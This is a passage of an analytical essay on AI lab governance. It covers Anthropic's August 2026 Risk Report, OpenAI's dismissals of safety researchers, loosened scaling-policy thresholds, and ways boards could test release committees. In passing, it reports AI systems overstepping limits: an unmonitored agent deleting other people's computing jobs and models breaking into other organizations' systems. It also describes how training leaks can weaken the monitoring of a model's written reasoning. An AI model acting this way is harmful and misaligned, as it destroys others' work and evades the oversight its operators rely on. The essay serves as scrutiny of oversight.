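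Better definitions of independence already exist. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act bars a company's auditor from also designing its financial information systems and makes the lead audit partners rotate every five years. Anthropic's own policy is also stricter than the Accord. When the company uses an external reviewer for a Risk Report, the policy bars the reviewing organization, the people doing the review, and anyone above them there from having a financial interest in Anthropic. Those individuals also may not have close personal relationships with Anthropic's staff, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the choice of reviewer. The other signatories could easily adopt these rules.

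But Anthropic has to hold such a review only if the trust asks for one, or if a report both covers models above a high threshold for automating AI research and leaves out important information. The trust has had the power to ask since April 2026. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), the trust did not use that power for the August report.

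### What Anthropic admitted in August

The August report is the best evidence for the fourth test. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it added filters that block help with biological weapons. For the next eleven months, those filters did not run on the platforms where outside contractors talk with its models and rate them. A setting meant only for internal use had switched off the blocking and the logging. About 50,000 people had access and exchanged about 133 million messages with the models. Many of the firms that supplied the contractors could not have screened out even an unsophisticated attacker.

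After discovering the gap, Anthropic used another of its models to search the conversations. The model flagged 1,197 as high-risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, and nearly all the rest came from contractors deliberately testing the models' defenses. Staff read the remaining 62, along with 30 of the deliberate tests, and found no clear misuse. They read only conversations the model had flagged, so their review is weak evidence about any it missed. Anthropic concluded that there was "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us" and corrected its February report, raising its estimate of the risk at that time from very low to low.

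thezvi quotes other failures from the same report. Anthropic reads a model's written reasoning to catch bad intentions, which works only if training does not reward reasoning that looks good. For one model, Mythos Preview, the reasoning was visible during scoring in 5.1% of the affected type of training episodes. The company had believed several times that it had removed almost all such leaks, then found more. It had also set up filters to keep transcripts of a deceptive model out of its training data, but someone had misconfigured them, and nobody noticed for several generations of models. One employee's unmonitored agent deleted other people's computing jobs.

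Most of these controls existed on paper, and nobody checked that they were running. Starling's sanctions screening failed in the same way. Anthropic's written safeguards could come to differ from its real ones without anyone being insincere, as Meyer and Rowan would have expected. An internal auditor with ordinary IT skills could have found the contractor gap by sending a forbidden request through every route into the models once a month.

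But a company that cared only about appearances would not have published any of this. thezvi, who had doubted that the reports would be useful, considered Anthropic's candor a moderately good sign, provided the company had not left out the worst. It is hard to check whether it did. Anthropic had one of its own models compare a draft with the company's internal messages, documents and code, and published the result. The review called one section "more reassuring than the full record supports" and objected to the redaction of an entire incident that was important for judging Anthropic's models. The review took 24 minutes, and Anthropic built the reviewer, so it is a poor substitute for the outside review that the trust could have ordered.

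OpenAI's record on disclosure is weaker, and the attack on Hugging Face is not the only example. According to *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (2026), an opinion article by Koch and two co-authors, the company kept at least one other incident quiet for weeks until outside investigators found it. Altman has said of such delays, "We have not been as fast as we would have liked."

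### People who report problems

Anthropic's policy lets employees report possible violations of it, anonymously if they wish. They can choose from at least two recipients, including an executive who doesn't report to the Responsible Scaling Officer. If a report concerns that officer, at least one recipient must be a director. The board receives a quarterly summary of the reports, whether or not they proved justified. The company promises to protect people from retaliation and not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop them from raising safety concerns in public.

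The policy is well designed, but it has no special route for a complaint about the chief executive, the person most able to punish someone for making it. Outsiders also can't tell whether anyone uses the process. Each year, Anthropic could publish the number of reports, how many it confirmed, and how many of the reporters who gave their names still worked there a year later. Zero reports at a company with more than 5,000 employees and the failures listed above would suggest that people don't trust the process.

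The evidence at OpenAI includes the dismissal of three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, on October 1, 2026, two days after Brockman signed the Accord. OpenAI said they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" and later repeated the accusation without publishing evidence.

The three deny it, writing in a letter that they did not believe they had dealt with outsiders "outside the mandates of our jobs". Koch reports that Korbak had been a contact for one of the independent evaluators investigating the Hugging Face attack. Balesni says OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he was "speaking too much to third party safety organizations". Wang says she accidentally opened an executive's email, which a technical error at OpenAI had left available to her, and reported it within minutes. Koch and his co-authors help whistleblowers,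 so they have a reason to believe the employees, but they also report the company's explanation.

Both accounts could be partly true. A researcher whose job is to help outside evaluators may pass on something the rules forbid, especially if the rules are unclear. A company with valuable secrets has to be able to dismiss people who leak them. To judge the case, an outsider would need to see the rule on what staff could share with evaluators, the messages the dismissed staff sent, and what OpenAI had done to people in sales or engineering who broke similar rules. If it had only warned them, the dismissals would look like punishment for talking to evaluators. OpenAI's board could ask an independent investigator to review this evidence and publish the findings.

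California's SB 53 protects many safety employees who report a serious danger to the authorities or to someone senior inside the company. It doesn't list private evaluators such as METR among the recipients, so it may not protect an employee who tells an evaluator too much. Whatever the truth about the three researchers' dismissals, their former colleagues have a reason to share less. That matters more now because the assessors whom four outside evaluators are placing inside OpenAI will depend on employees to tell them where to look. The company's decision in November to admit these assessors is evidence against the harshest reading of the dismissals, that it wanted to shut evaluators out.

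### When rules loosen

In its first scaling policies, Anthropic pledged not to train or deploy models unless it had adequate safeguards for them. It dropped that pledge in February 2026, arguing that the world may be less safe if one careful company stops while its competitors continue. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, said that unilateral commitments did not make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead" (quoted in Sofi, 2026, *The World Has Arms Control Regimes*).

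The argument is serious, but Anthropic's use of it is open to two objections. Anthropic acknowledged in the new policy that the situation it feared had not yet arisen, so it gave up the pledge before it had lost anything by keeping it. And if the problem is that stopping alone would put any company at too great a disadvantage, the remedy is a rule for everyone. The Centre for the Governance of AI drew that conclusion and found that the company's efforts to get such regulation "seem to lag behind what its own logic suggests". Anthropic has since done more, and in autumn 2026 Amodei called for a law to slow development. The company also delayed its next training run by six weeks, though no pledge required it to.

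The delay doesn't make the old pledge unnecessary. A pledge matters most when the company doesn't want to keep it, and a company that pauses only when its leaders think best can also decide not to pause.

Anthropic publishes every version of the policy with a list of changes, so anyone can compare the dates with its releases.

| Date | Change | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| May 14, 2025 | Security standard no longer covers sophisticated insiders | Looser, eight days before Claude Opus 4, the first model to need that standard |
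| February 24, 2026 | Pledge to pause dropped; regular Risk Reports added | Looser on stopping, tighter on disclosure |
| April 29, 2026 | Trust can demand outside reviews and must approve the reviewers | Tighter |
| May 26, 2026 | New threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons | Mostly looser, two weeks before Fable 5 |
| July 8, 2026 | Fully unredacted reports go to at least 200 employees instead of all regular staff; public version must disclose that it has redactions | Mixed |

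The May 2026 change deserves the closest look. Under the old wording, a model reached the threshold if it could "significantly help" a capable team make weapons far deadlier than past catastrophes such as COVID-19. The new wording requires a model to be able to stand in for scarce world-class experts, although the weapons need only be about as deadly as COVID-19. The Next Web reports that Anthropic thinks its models may significantly help the relevant attackers but don't meet the new threshold. Some might well have met the old one. Anthropic says the new wording better matches the danger it worries about, which may be true.

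thezvi expects AI companies to rewrite a threshold whenever a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless, and to act as if a model had crossed it when the danger is obvious. He thinks the decisions so far have been good. But he would prefer companies to honor a threshold even when they think the case shouldn't count, because people in a hurry to release a model will find reasons to make an exception.

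A waiting period before looser rules take effect would help. If the wait were 90 days from publication, a lab releasing a model every four weeks would have to launch about three more under the old rule, so it could not loosen a threshold to let through a model that was ready to launch. Tighter rules could apply at once.

### Decisions that cost money

The best argument against calling the labs' governance theater is that they have made expensive decisions, when a company that only wanted to look careful could have done something cheaper. OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of their training after their models broke into other organizations' systems. The AI-generated summary in OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) describes Anthropic's pause as a halt in AI training, which is broader than the company's own account.

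But those decisions followed public embarrassment, when the company had a strong incentive to look careful. An expensive decision that nobody outside had asked for is better evidence, and the August report describes one. While training the model that became Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic found that a bug was teaching it to misbehave as well as to report misbehavior. Fixing the bug largely corrected the problem, but the company still retrained the model from a point before the error. It didn't say how much this cost.

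A decision that hurts a company's business also doesn't show that reviewers caused it, and Amodei announced the six-week delay himself. Whether reviewers or the chief executive made the decision matters when the chief executive is replaced or changes his mind. Neither company has published a case in which reviewers stopped something the chief executive wanted, although Kolter's two delays may come close.

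Directors can test a release committee without waiting for such a case. In 2015 American news organizations reported that undercover government testers had carried fake weapons and explosives through airport security in 67 of 70 attempts, although screeners were confiscating real guns from passengers nearly every day. A board could similarly ask an outside evaluator to write several safety cases, each with a serious flaw, such as an untested claim that agents can't reach the internet, and mix them in with the real ones. If the committee approved eight out of ten, the directors would learn more from that than from years of minutes. The committee must not know which cases are fake, and someone has to make sure that no researcher acts on a fake one that it approves.
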